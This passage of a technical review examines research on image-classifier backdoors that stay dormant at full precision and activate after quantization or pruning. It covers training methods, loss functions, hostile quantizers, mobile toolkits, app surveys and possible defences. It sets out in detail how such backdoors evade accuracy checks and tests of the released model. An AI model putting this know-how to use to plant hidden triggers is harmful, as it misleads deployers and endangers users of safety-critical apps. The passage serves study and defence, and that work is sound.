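| GTSRB | MobileNet | 97.9% → 97.7% | 73.9% ± 31.9 | 96.6% ± 6.5 |

A deployer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. Quantization lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and at full precision the backdoored models were within 0.7 points of clean ones. The trigger also had little effect before quantization. With the white square added, the full-precision models still classified at least 91.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of traffic signs correctly.

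The large deviations show that the attack is less dependable than its averages suggest. Quantization very likely activated the backdoor almost perfectly in four of the models and hardly at all in the fifth, since four models near 99% and one near 5% would give roughly the reported average of 80.0% and deviation of 37.2. The quantized ResNet-18s' accuracy on images with the trigger, 26.9% ± 31.4, fits the same pattern.

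An attacker can work around failed training runs by quantizing each finished model with the same public tool the deployer is likely to use, checking whether the backdoor works, and discarding the failures. The average over all runs is a fair measure of how reliable the training is, but a real attacker would publish only a model that had passed this test.

The simpler version was more consistent, though it sometimes reduced accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, its full-precision VGG-16 models averaged 90.4% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for clean models. A buyer might notice the 2.5-point gap, but only if they knew what accuracy to expect from a VGG-16.

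### Unfamiliar calibration images

Tian and colleagues tested whether an attack built around the weights alone would survive other calibration images. They calibrated the same models with similar images, using photographs from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 models and Chinese traffic signs for the GTSRB models. They also calibrated both groups of models with photographs of house numbers, which resemble neither dataset.

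| Data | Network | Main version: training images | Main version: similar images | Main version: house numbers | Simpler version: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 94.7% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 80.0% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.1% | 68.4% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 88.1% | 79.4% | 56.5% | 76.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
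| GTSRB | MobileNet | 73.9% | 60.4% | 67.8% | 88.7% |

House-number images reduced attack success in every row. The main version lost 1 point on one network and almost 32 on another. The simpler version, which had looked stronger, lost 30 to 38 points on CIFAR-10. Many of these averages have deviations of 30 points or more across only five models, so smaller differences, such as the one between 60.4% and 67.8% for MobileNet, mean little.

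The choice of calibration images doesn't affect how the weights are rounded, so the drop must come from the activations. Images of house numbers may never drive some activations as high as the trigger does. The toolkit would then set the range for those activations too low and clip anything above it, which would weaken the trigger's effect on later layers.

Unusual calibration images offer little defence. Clean accuracy varied by no more than about 0.1 points between the three calibration sets, so it would not show the deployer which set was safer. Deployers also normally pick calibration images that resemble what the model will see in use, and the backdoor worked best with such images.

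### Results at 8 and 4 bits

Hong and colleagues used four networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The table shows the attack success rate at full precision and after quantization.

| Data | Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 9.6% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
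| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 0.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

Hong and colleagues appear to count all test images, including those that already belong to the target class, so a model that ignored the trigger completely would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The 11.3% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is therefore only slightly above the score of a model that ignored the trigger. Compared with these baselines, six of the eight backdoors were almost perfectly dormant at full precision. The other two, in VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, already responded to the trigger on roughly a fifth of images,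 which might make them easier to detect.

The VGG16 on CIFAR-10 is also the only model in which 8-bit quantization failed to activate the backdoor. The architecture is probably not the cause, because VGG16 reached 99.4% on Tiny ImageNet, and Tian's group got 99.7% from a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The table gives one figure per model and no deviations, so the failure may have been an unlucky run like those in the experiments by Tian's group.

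Coarser rounding makes the attack easier. When Hong and colleagues reduced the weight of the backdoor term in the objective to a tenth, ResNet18's attack success at 8 bits fell from 99.2% to 85.9%, but at 4 bits it stayed at 100%. However, a 4-bit model may be too inaccurate to be worth deploying. On Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2's backdoor succeeded 97.1% of the time at 4 bits, but the model classified only 14.8% of clean images correctly. The low accuracy was due more to the 4-bit format than to the attack, since a MobileNetV2 without the backdoor classified only 2.0% correctly.

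### Whether quantization does this by accident

Quantization disturbs every network a little, so it could change attack success even if no one designed the backdoor that way. To measure this effect, Hong and colleagues trained 40 AlexNets with ordinary backdoors and quantized them. Attack success changed by 7 to 12 points, with an average of about 9.6. The dormant backdoors in the table gained 72 to 99 points in attack success at 8 bits, except for the one that failed.

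The comparison is limited because an ordinary backdoor already works almost every time at full precision (98.5% for an AlexNet in the same paper), so its success rate has almost no room to rise. The 40 models therefore show how much quantization disturbs an active backdoor, but not how often it might activate a dormant one by chance. The size and direction of the effect are better evidence against accidental activation. Where quantization greatly changed an ordinary backdoor's success rate, the rate fell. At 4 bits, it dropped from 98.3% to 34.9% in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and from 98.9% to zero in a MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet. A dormant backdoor trained for the same format worked at least 97% of the time in both cases.

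Hong and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could ruin a model's accuracy after quantization, with no trigger involved, by making the model unusually sensitive to small weight changes in general. Quantizing an AlexNet trained this way to 8 bits reduced its accuracy only from 82.6% to 82.4%. When they trained an AlexNet with an explicit objective for its quantized copy, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 22.3%. The attacker has to train the model for the particular changes that rounding will make.

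The same approach can produce narrower failures. One ResNet18 classified 98.9% of images in a chosen class correctly at full precision and none of them at 8 bits, while its accuracy on the other nine classes hardly changed. Researchers later extended quantization-activated behaviour to language models.

### When the deployer uses a different quantizer

In the experiments so far, the attacker correctly guessed how the deployer would round the weights. The deployer's scheme could differ from the attacker's guess in how many weights share a scale. Per-layer quantization uses one scale for a whole layer, and per-channel quantization gives each filter its own. If the weights in a layer run from −0.64 to 0.64, the per-layer scale at 8 bits is 0.005. A filter whose weights run only from −0.08 to 0.08 would get a per-channel scale of 0.000625, an eighth as large. A weight of 0.0026 in this filter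 would round up to 0.005 with the per-layer scale, but down to 0.0025 with the per-channel scale.

Hong and colleagues tested such mismatches on the models meant to lose accuracy, not on the backdoored ones. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8 bits. An accuracy of about 10% means the attack worked completely, since random guessing would achieve the same.

| Network | Clean model | Trained for per-layer, deployed per-channel | Trained for per-channel, deployed per-layer |
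|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.2% | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| VGG16 | 84.6% | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| ResNet18 | 93.6% | 93.2% | 10.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Attacks trained for per-layer quantization failed on three of the four networks when the deployer used per-channel quantization. Attacks trained for per-channel quantization worked with both schemes at 8 bits, though less well in some coarser formats. At 4 bits, for example, the ResNet18 trained for per-channel quantization kept 51.6% accuracy when deployed with per-layer quantization.

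This limits what the main backdoor results show. Hong and colleagues obtained the 99.2% result for ResNet18 with per-layer quantization, but they describe per-channel quantization as a default in PyTorch and TensorFlow. A backdoor trained with per-channel quantization would probably transfer as the accuracy attack did, but the granularity experiment did not include one.

The experiments also tested backdoors against quantizers that handle outliers. One such method, OCS, removes outliers among the weights, but it did not help. The ResNet18 backdoor still succeeded about 99% of the time at 8 bits. A single very large weight stretches a layer's range and makes the steps coarser for all its other weights. An attack could exploit this by planting a few huge weights, and removing them would defeat it, but the trained models contained no such weights. A clean ResNet18 and the compromised ones had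 nearly identical weight distributions, with the same minimum and maximum.

The results for two other methods are harder to interpret because the paper's main text and appendix give different figures. For ACIQ, which limits extreme activations, attack success on ResNet18 at 8 bits is about 99% in the main text but 12.0% in the full results in the appendix. The lower figure would mean that the backdoor stayed dormant. For OMSE, which chooses scales that minimize the squared rounding error, the main text gives about 25%, rising to 88% with activation limits switched off, while the appendix gives 97.7%. If the lower figures are right, limiting activations interferes with the backdoor. That would fit the calibration experiment by Tian's group, in which changing only the activation ranges also weakened the attack. Until someone repeats these tests, they are poor evidence for or against ACIQ and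 OMSE as defences.

A deployer could try to keep a backdoor dormant by choosing an uncommon quantizer, but couldn't be sure it differed enough from those the attacker trained for. The attacker can also include several formats in the training objective, as Hong's group did with bit-widths.

### Attackers who do not control all of training

The attacker in these experiments trains and publishes the whole model. Hong and colleagues also considered an attacker who contributes to someone else's training. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their weight updates to a central server. The server combines the updates, often using a protocol that prevents it from inspecting any single one.

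In a simulation, 100 participants with 500 CIFAR-10 images each trained an AlexNet together. The attacker controlled five of them. The server picked ten participants at random in each round, so about 42% of rounds included at least one of the attacker's. These five behaved normally for roughly 2,000 rounds, then began sending updates calculated from the joint objective on their own images. Over the next 350 rounds, attack success in the quantized model rose from 20% to 81%. At full precision, attack success stayed below 20%, and the model's accuracy stayed above 78%.

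So an attacker can plant a dormant backdoor without choosing the final weights. This is more surprising than it would be for an ordinary backdoor, because a dormant one depends on small details of the weights that honest participants keep changing. However, the evidence comes from one simulation with an old, simple network, and the server did not try to filter out unusual updates. The attacker's updates also continued to affect the model until the end of the experiment, so the result doesn't show how long the backdoor would last if the honest participants continued alone.

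In transfer learning, the victim takes a finished model and retrains part of it for a new task. Hong and colleagues started with a backdoored ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet and retrained only its last layer to classify CIFAR-10 images. After quantization, the new model labelled 70% of images with the trigger as birds. The trigger still caused errors, but the attacker could not have known which CIFAR-10 class would replace the original target class. Retraining every layer removed the backdoor.

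In *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack*, Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2024) designed an attack that works only through the training data and assumes no knowledge of the victim's model. The attacker alternates between training a substitute model and training a generator that produces the trigger pattern. The victim then trains a different model on the poisoned data. The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity faces) and ImageNet10 (ten classes of larger photographs).

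This attack removes the strongest assumption in the 2021 experiments, that the victim accepts a model from a malicious trainer. It could therefore also affect a developer who trains a model in-house on images gathered from the internet. The attacker has to influence how the victim's weights will round without seeing them, so the trigger must help produce an effect that the joint objective produced in the earlier attacks. An optimized pattern can do this by exploiting features that many networks learn from the same data. A plain white square was enough when the attacker controlled the training.

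### A hostile quantizer

Some deployers never quantize a model themselves. *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains*, a 2021 paper from Fudan University, points out that quantizing a network well takes expertise, and that third parties have begun to offer free, already quantized networks. Someone who downloads one has to trust both how it was trained and how it was quantized.

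*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) presents QuRA, an attack that changes only how weights are rounded and does not tamper with training. The developer gives a clean model to a quantization service or runs it through an open-source tool, and malicious code in the service or tool chooses whether weights are rounded up or down. The code needs a small set of unlabelled calibration images, which the developer already supplies for quantization.

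QuRA first computes a trigger pattern that pushes the model towards the target class as far as possible. It then works through the network one layer at a time. For each weight, it estimates which direction of rounding would strengthen the backdoor and which would preserve accuracy. Where both favour the same direction, it rounds that way. Where they conflict, it sides with the backdoor for a small share of weights, those that help the backdoor most in proportion to the harm they do to accuracy. It chooses the remaining directions by minimizing

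‖Wx − Ŵx‖² + λ_P Σ (1 − |2V − 1|^β)

W is the layer's original weight matrix, Ŵ is the quantized one, and x is the layer's input for clean images. The squared difference measures how much quantization changes the layer's output. V is the rounding choice for a weight, 0 for down and 1 for up. During the search, V can take any value in between, and the sum penalizes these intermediate values, adding 1 for a weight with V = 0.5 and nothing for V = 0 or 1. In the last layer, QuRA also adds the cross-entropy for the target class on images with the trigger, as in the joint objective.

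| Data | Network | Attack success, 4 bits | Attack success, 8 bits | Clean accuracy at 8 bits, normal → QuRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 35.1% | 92.1% → 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 99.9% | 61.3% | 91.1% → 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 99.99% | 99.2% | 97.5% → 97.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 78.5% | 95.3% | 53.4% → 20.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 89.9% | 98.5% | 50.7% → 41.1% |
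| Tiny ImageNet | ViT | 99.96% | 98.1% | 73.7% → 74.7% |

ViT, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, was vulnerable in both formats. The two older networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, were generally harder to attack at 8 bits, where rounding up instead of down changes a weight only slightly. With ResNet-18, QuRA failed on most CIFAR-10 images, and on Tiny ImageNet it lowered accuracy so much that a deployer would reject the model. VGG-16 also lost almost 10 points of accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the attack worked on 61.3% of images and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100, it worked on 83.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. A malicious trainer does better at 8 bits because training can adjust the weights before they are rounded, while QuRA can only change how they are rounded.

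QuRA depends heavily on optimizing the trigger. On ResNet-18 at 4 bits, the attack's success rate fell from 87.8% to 3.3% when the researchers used an unoptimized trigger of the same size. In some cases, the optimized trigger partly worked even before quantization. The full-precision ViT for Tiny ImageNet assigned 30.9% of images with the trigger to the target class, so QuRA was partly amplifying a weakness that the clean model already had.

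In the experiments by Tian's and Hong's groups, the attacker did not have to control quantization, only to predict what an honest deployer would do. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* therefore overstates what earlier attackers needed when it says they had to control both training and quantization. The attacker in that paper's own method, QuRA, does not need to predict the deployer's choices but has to compromise the quantization tool or service. The full-precision model contains no dormant backdoor, and an honest quantizer would produce a safe model from it. Tests of the released model would correctly find no backdoor, but the deployer would still end up with one after quantization.

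This kind of attack leaves evidence that a malicious trainer's does not. A deployer who keeps the original model can compare its weights with the quantized ones and look for any that the tool did not round to the nearest value. The 2021 attacks would pass this check because the quantizer rounds every weight correctly. The check is not conclusive, because legitimate tools also depart from nearest rounding to improve accuracy, using methods like the one Nagel and colleagues introduced in 2020, which QuRA adapts. It would be more reliable to quantize the original again with a trusted copy of the same tool and compare the results.

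## Tests on mobile quantization toolkits and evidence from real deployments

Ma and colleagues tested dormant backdoors on converters that app developers used at the time, mainly Google's TensorFlow Lite and, more briefly, PyTorch Mobile. In their paper, revised in 2023, they report a more dependable attack than the ones from Tian's and Hong's groups. Standard 8-bit conversion raised attack success from about 1% or less to almost 100% in all nine combinations of network and dataset. There is much less evidence from real deployments. Surveys of app stores show how often apps contain quantized or reused models, but not whether any of those models has a backdoor.

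### Why joint training was unstable

Ma and colleagues first tried a joint objective like the one Tian's group used, on a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. After about 50 epochs, the quantized model's clean accuracy fell and then fluctuated widely. The attack success rate rose around the same time, but it also fluctuated and never became reliably high. The researchers could not find a good point to stop training.

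The proposed explanation is that terms in the objective can pull the same weights in opposite directions. A change that helps the full-precision model can push some weights across a rounding boundary, which alters the quantized model, and the next change may push them back.

The quantized model was also too slow. At about six seconds per image, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would have taken roughly 83 hours. Ma and colleagues therefore wrote an emulator that rounds numbers as TensorFlow Lite does but stores the results in floating-point format, which desktop computers handle quickly. For example, an input of 5.3 becomes 5.0 instead of the integer 5.

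### Planting the backdoor first

The final method has two steps. In the first, the attacker trains an ordinary backdoored model, much as Gu and colleagues did in 2017. This model responds to the trigger both at full precision and after quantization. The attacker records the quantized version's integers and scales, because the deployer should end up with that version.

In the second step, the attacker trains the full-precision model to ignore the trigger while keeping the quantized version the same. The loss is

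l(f(x), y) + l(f(x_tr), y) + λ·[(1/n) Σ (q − q₀)² + (s − s₀)²]

The symbols l, f, x, x_tr and y mean the same as in the joint objective. The first two terms are small when f classifies both kinds of image correctly. In the bracket, n is the number of weights, q is the integer a weight currently rounds to, q₀ is the integer recorded after the first step, and s and s₀ are the current and recorded scales. The bracket is zero when the quantized model has not changed, and λ sets how much any change counts.

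After each update, the attacker's training program also pulls back any weight that has moved more than half a quantization step from its value at the end of the first stage, and resets every scale to its recorded value.

Suppose the scale is 0.005 and a weight is 0.045 after the first step, so the toolkit stores it as 9. During the second step, the weight can move anywhere between 0.0425 and 0.0475 and still be stored as 9. If it ends up at 0.043, the full-precision model uses 0.043 and the quantized model uses 0.045. Small changes like this across all the weights were enough to remove the backdoor at full precision.

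Under the half-step limit, a weight is guaranteed to round to the same integer only if it starts close to a whole number of steps. A weight at 9.4 steps rounds to 9, but it could move to 9.9 and round to 10. Ma and colleagues call a start near a whole number ideal. In other cases, the penalty in the bracket makes the weight less likely to cross the rounding boundary.

The scale has to stay fixed because changing it would move all the rounding boundaries. In a test on ResNet18, attack success after quantization stayed near 100% only when the program enforced both limits. Otherwise, attack success declined as the full-precision model unlearned the backdoor.

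This avoids most of the conflict in joint training. The quantized model already has its backdoor when the second step begins, so the attacker only has to change the full-precision model while keeping its weights within the ranges that round to the same quantized values.

### Results in TensorFlow Lite

Ma and colleagues used CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs), and MNIST (handwritten digits). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the image. They used TensorFlow Lite to convert each finished model to 8-bit weights and activations.

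| Data | Network | Attack success, before → after conversion | Clean accuracy, before → after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG16 | 1.0% → 99.3% | 99.3% → 99.6% |
| MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.2% → 100.0% | 99.4% → 99.7% |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.2% → 100.0% | 99.5% → 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.8% → 99.4% | 92.4% → 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.6% → 99.7% | 93.9% → 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.5% → 99.8% | 94.2% → 93.8% |
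| GTSRB | VGG16 | 0.4% → 98.8% | 98.7% → 98.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 0.3% → 99.8% | 98.7% → 98.7% |
| GTSRB | ResNet50 | 0.3% → 99.5% | 98.7% → 99.1% |

The backdoors were almost completely dormant before conversion, with attack success rates of 0.2% to 1.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute these successes to ordinary classification errors, since a clean model also misclassifies a few images as the target class. They report that attack success barely varied when they repeated the attack ten times.

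The backdoors were hard to detect from clean accuracy. At full precision, the backdoored models were within 0.7 percentage points of models without a backdoor, and conversion changed their accuracy by less than half a point. In six of the nine cases accuracy rose slightly, which is unusual because converting the clean models changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points. A likely reason is that conversion undoes the second step and restores the model from the first, which may be slightly more or less accurate. A deployer checking for a loss of accuracy would be unlikely to see a small gain as a problem.

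### Other settings and calibration images

Ma and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 models they had built for TensorFlow Lite's full 8-bit quantization and converted them with two of the toolkit's other methods. One calculates activation ranges separately for each image, and the other stores activations as 16-bit integers. Attack success was between 99.4% and 99.8% in every case, as expected if the backdoor depends on the weights, because all three methods round the weights identically and differ only in how they treat activations.

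The converter can also store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which Ma and colleagues did not test. Near 0.045, neighbouring values in that format are about 0.00003 apart, compared with 0.005 in the 8-bit example. The converted model would be almost identical to the full-precision one, so the backdoor would probably stay dormant. But according to Google, this format only halves a model's size and does not help on chips that cannot do floating-point arithmetic.

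PyTorch Mobile had two back-ends for running models, one for desktop computers and one for the ARM chips in phones, and they quantized weights differently. With a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time at full precision and 99.5% of the time after quantization with either back-end. This result is broader than that of Tian's group, but it covers only one network and one dataset.

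Ma and colleagues also converted a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 using three different calibration sets of 100 images each.

| Calibration images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (training data) | 92.7% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs) | 91.4% | 99.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 90.9% | 100% |

The traffic sign images reduced clean accuracy by almost two points, so they clearly disturbed the activations. The trigger still worked, presumably because the backdoor is in the weights.

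That explanation is incomplete, because the attack by Tian's group also relied on the weights, and it lost 11 points on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 calibrated with images of house numbers. The training method may account for the difference. In the two-step attack, the quantized model starts as an ordinary backdoored model with a strong response to the trigger, so it may still predict the target class when the toolkit clips some activations. Joint training may produce a weaker response to the trigger. But Ma and colleagues tested only one network this way, and the losses in the earlier experiments varied widely between networks.

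### A comparison by competitors

Ma and colleagues present their method as far more reliable than joint training. As evidence, they cite the 2022 journal version of Tian's paper, which reports an average attack success of 88.4%, with a standard deviation of 27.8, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They add that Tian's group got even this result only by attacking the last convolutional layer instead of the whole network.

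The comparison favours the newer method because the main version of the attack by Tian's group also had to imitate a clean model, which Ma and colleagues did not attempt. The simpler version averaged 99.1% on the same network and data, and seven of the eight backdoors by Hong's group worked at 8 bits. Joint training can evidently succeed, although Ma and colleagues could not make it work dependably.

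They also compare each group's worst result, although the groups tested different networks. The worst figure they give for Tian's group, 82.7%, comes from MobileNet on traffic signs. Ma and colleagues did not test MobileNet, which is a significant gap in a study of mobile toolkits because MobileNet was designed for phones and is common in real apps.

The two-step method is probably more reliable, given how it works and how little the repeated runs varied. Without an independent test of both methods on the same networks, it is uncertain how much more reliable it is.

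### Google's reply

According to Ma and colleagues, the TensorFlow Lite team replied that it could not prevent the attack by changing its own implementation. Theirs is the only account of this reply, but the claim is plausible because an attacker can run any public converter to see how it rounds.

A different rounding rule might defeat backdoors built for the old one, but attackers could then build new ones. The reply does not rule out other measures, such as a warning in the documentation or a tool that tests the converted model for backdoors.

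### The toolkits in 2026

Both toolkits have changed since these experiments. TensorFlow Lite is now called LiteRT, but it still converts weights to 8-bit integers. If a developer turns on the default optimization and supplies no sample images, LiteRT quantizes the weights in advance and computes activation ranges while the model runs. Ma and colleagues' backdoors worked in this mode.

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* describes per-channel scales, which are commonly used for filter weights. Most of the attacks that Hong's group had trained for per-layer quantization failed under per-channel scales. The two-step method should work with either scheme, because the attacker can run the public converter and hold the resulting scales fixed. It would therefore probably work on LiteRT, but this is an inference from the documentation, and a new test would be needed to confirm it.

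PyTorch no longer actively supports PyTorch Mobile, which never left beta despite wide use in production. Its replacement is ExecuTorch, which PyTorch's *Introducing ExecuTorch 1.0* (2025) describes as ready for production. Each ExecuTorch back-end has its own quantization rules. According to PyTorch's *Quantization Overview*, the options can include 8-bit or 4-bit precision and per-layer or per-channel scales. An attacker therefore has more to guess than with PyTorch Mobile. However, many developers will probably copy the documentation's examples. PyTorch's example for ExecuTorch's standard processor back-end quantizes a MobileNetV2 image classifier with per-channel scales.

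The official instructions focus on accuracy. TensorFlow's tutorial *Post-training dynamic range quantization* measures a digit classifier's accuracy before and after conversion. PyTorch's overview recommends benchmarking the quantized model on its own task or, as a cruder check, comparing its outputs with the original model's. Neither document mentions a security test.

Testing a quantized model for backdoors is now easier than Ma and colleagues suggested when they explained why users would inspect only the original. In ExecuTorch's standard procedure, the quantized model is still a normal PyTorch model until the developer prepares it for a particular device, so a tester can run it on a desktop computer before then. Detectors that need gradients may require some adaptation, and PyTorch warns that calculations on the device can differ slightly.

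A tester can also use a real phone. In *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, Eslami Abyane and Hemmati did this in 2021 after finding that quantized TensorFlow models ran slowly in an emulator. They loaded TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile models onto a phone and tested them with 3,000 photographs, slightly altered to cause misclassification.

Their results could give a deployer false confidence. Quantization made the models more resistant to the altered photographs in every case, with median improvements of 2.4% to 23.8% depending on the attack. But these were benign models, whose weights nobody had arranged to exploit rounding. Quantization can still activate a backdoor in a malicious model.

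### Quantized and reused models in apps

A dormant backdoor can reach an app's users only if the app's developer takes a model from an untrustworthy source and quantizes it. App surveys provide some evidence on both steps, though most of it is several years old.

In *Smart at what cost?*, Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues (2021) extracted 1,666 models from 16,653 popular free Google Play apps sampled in April 2021, about twice as many models as in a similar sample from the previous year. Among the TensorFlow Lite models, 20.3% had 8-bit weights and 10.3% had 8-bit activations. Quantization was the most common form of compression, and the researchers found no pruning or weight clustering. However, they could have missed pruned models because they searched mainly for telltale layer names, and developers often remove the ones for pruning before release.

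Reuse was much more common. Only 318 of the 1,666 models were unique. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a similar proportion, with 800 unique models among the 3,845 it collected from about 15,000 apps. Many of these models came from software kits supplied by companies such as SenseTime, and different apps contained different versions of the same kit. A backdoor in one supplier's model could therefore reach many apps.

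Developers who reuse models may get them from a large, trusted supplier. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, extracted 267 TensorFlow Lite models from 62,822 Android apps and found that 182 were identical copies from Google's Mobile Vision framework. Of the other 85, 43 were structurally very similar to models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public repository. To exploit this kind of reuse, an attacker would have to compromise a large supplier or get a malicious model accepted by a repository that developers trust.

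Many developers also retrain a public model for their own task. Hong's group found that retraining every layer removed a dormant backdoor, but retraining only the last layer did not stop the trigger from causing errors. Both practices occur in apps. Huang and colleagues found that six of the 43 models shared more than 95% of their parameters with the public version. Almeida and colleagues found that, after excluding duplicates, 4.2% of models differed from another model in at most three layers.

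The surveys do not show who quantized the models. Huang and colleagues list ten apps with image classifiers retrained from public models, and three of the model files appear to be quantized, since their names contain "quant" or "8bit". If the developers quantized these models after downloading them, a test of the downloaded file could have missed a dormant backdoor. But Google also offers models that are already quantized, and if the developers started from one of those, the test would have covered the quantized version.

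Image classifiers may also make up only a small share of the models in apps. Almeida and colleagues identified 1,495 vision models but categorized only seven as image classifiers. More than half were object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. Ma and colleagues expect object detectors to be vulnerable too, but did not test any.

iPhone apps are harder to study because Apple's Core ML format hides a model's weights. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, found 1,883 models in 334 of the 2,907 apps they had collected by September 2022. They had deliberately included apps likely to contain models. Among the 2,312 top-rated free apps in their sample, 190 contained at least one, or about 8%. Some models had started out in TensorFlow Lite format before developers converted them to Core ML, so a model can go through more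 than one conversion before it reaches a user.

### Backdoors in models from real apps

Researchers have planted ordinary backdoors in models taken from real apps. For *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), Wei, Fan and colleagues collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models, 40 of them image classifiers. The models whose purpose they could clearly establish included ones for recognising traffic signs, banknotes, pneumonia and retinal diseases, and errors in some of these tasks could do serious harm.

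In one attack, the attacker extracts a model from an app, rebuilds it in a form that allows further training, adds a backdoor, converts the model back and puts it back in the app. The attacker tampers with the model after the developer has finished with it, so the backdoor doesn't need to stay dormant during earlier tests. The attacker still needs a way to get the altered app or model onto the victim's device.

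Rebuilding a model could also help defenders inspect converted files, a task Ma and colleagues considered too difficult for ordinary users. Wei and colleagues copied the layers and weights from TensorFlow Lite files into Keras, a standard training library, and checked that the rebuilt models gave the same results. For a quantized file, a tester would also have to reproduce the rounding of the activations. This still requires a specialist, but a repository or security company could do it.

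As of January 2025, Wei and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt to backdoor models from real apps, DeepPayload, which adds a trigger detector and a few extra operations to a finished model. Both DeepPayload and their own attack were research demonstrations, and neither involved a dormant backdoor.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that criminals have not used such a backdoor, because a wrong answer on a picture with the trigger could pass for an ordinary mistake. In their surveys, Almeida's, Huang's and Hu's groups measured properties such as speed, similarity and resistance to altered images, but did not look for backdoors. Finding one would require running detectors on the compressed models themselves.

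## Training experiments on pruning, weight clustering and low-rank compression

Pruning deletes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas quantization shifts every weight a little. An attacker who wants pruning to activate a backdoor therefore has to predict which weights the deployer's tool will delete. Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can do this even when an automatic tool decides how much to prune from each layer. Guo and colleagues later attacked 2:4 sparsity, where the tool's choices are regular enough for the attacker to determine them in advance. Evans and Tanner activated backdoors with low-rank compression and repeated earlier tests on pruning and quantization. Searches found no published test of weight clustering.

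### Predicting an automatic pruning tool

Tian and colleagues pruned whole filters, starting with those whose weights had the smallest total magnitude. The attacker trains the weights and so controls which filters are smallest. But it is harder for the attacker to predict how many filters the pruning tool will delete from each layer, because the tool divides the overall cut among the layers in a way that depends on the model.

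Suppose an attacker expects the pruning tool to delete the 30 smallest of a layer's 100 filters and uses those 30 to suppress the backdoor. If the tool deletes only 20, the other ten may keep the backdoor dormant. If it deletes 40, it also removes ten filters that the backdoor or ordinary classification depends on.

To predict how much the tool will prune from each layer, the attacker trains a clean model with the same architecture, runs the tool on it at the expected overall rate, and records the rate for each layer. The attacker then trains the backdoored model with the same joint objective as in the quantization attack, except that the compressed copy f̂ is pruned at the recorded rates. Unlike the quantization attack, this training does not need the straight-through estimator, because the pruned copy has an exact gradient for the weights it keeps and none for those that were removed.

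The finished model differs from the clean model, so the tool may divide the cuts differently this time. The attacker can check by running the tool again. If the rates have changed, the attacker trains another model with the new rates and repeats the process until the predicted rates match the ones the tool chooses. They may never match, but the first attempt was usually close enough. The exception was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the simpler version of the attack, which does not imitate a clean model. Its attack success rate averaged 73.1% at first and 98.2% after the researchers repeated the process.

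The table shows results at an overall pruning rate of 0.3, averaged over five models with different target classes. Tian and colleagues also tried rates of 0.4 and 0.5 and describe those results as similar.

| Data | Network | Clean accuracy, before → after pruning | Attack success after pruning, main version | Attack success after pruning, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.8% → 88.9% | 89.5% ± 8.3 | 97.7% ± 1.5 |
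| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.9% → 91.6% | 96.8% ± 1.5 | 98.2% ± 2.0 (repeated) |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 92.1% → 90.8% | 91.0% ± 8.9 | 80.5% ± 16.4 |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 97.4% → 96.7% | 92.8% ± 6.9 | 82.9% ± 11.2 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 98.5% → 96.4% | 99.4% ± 0.3 | 96.7% ± 5.8 |
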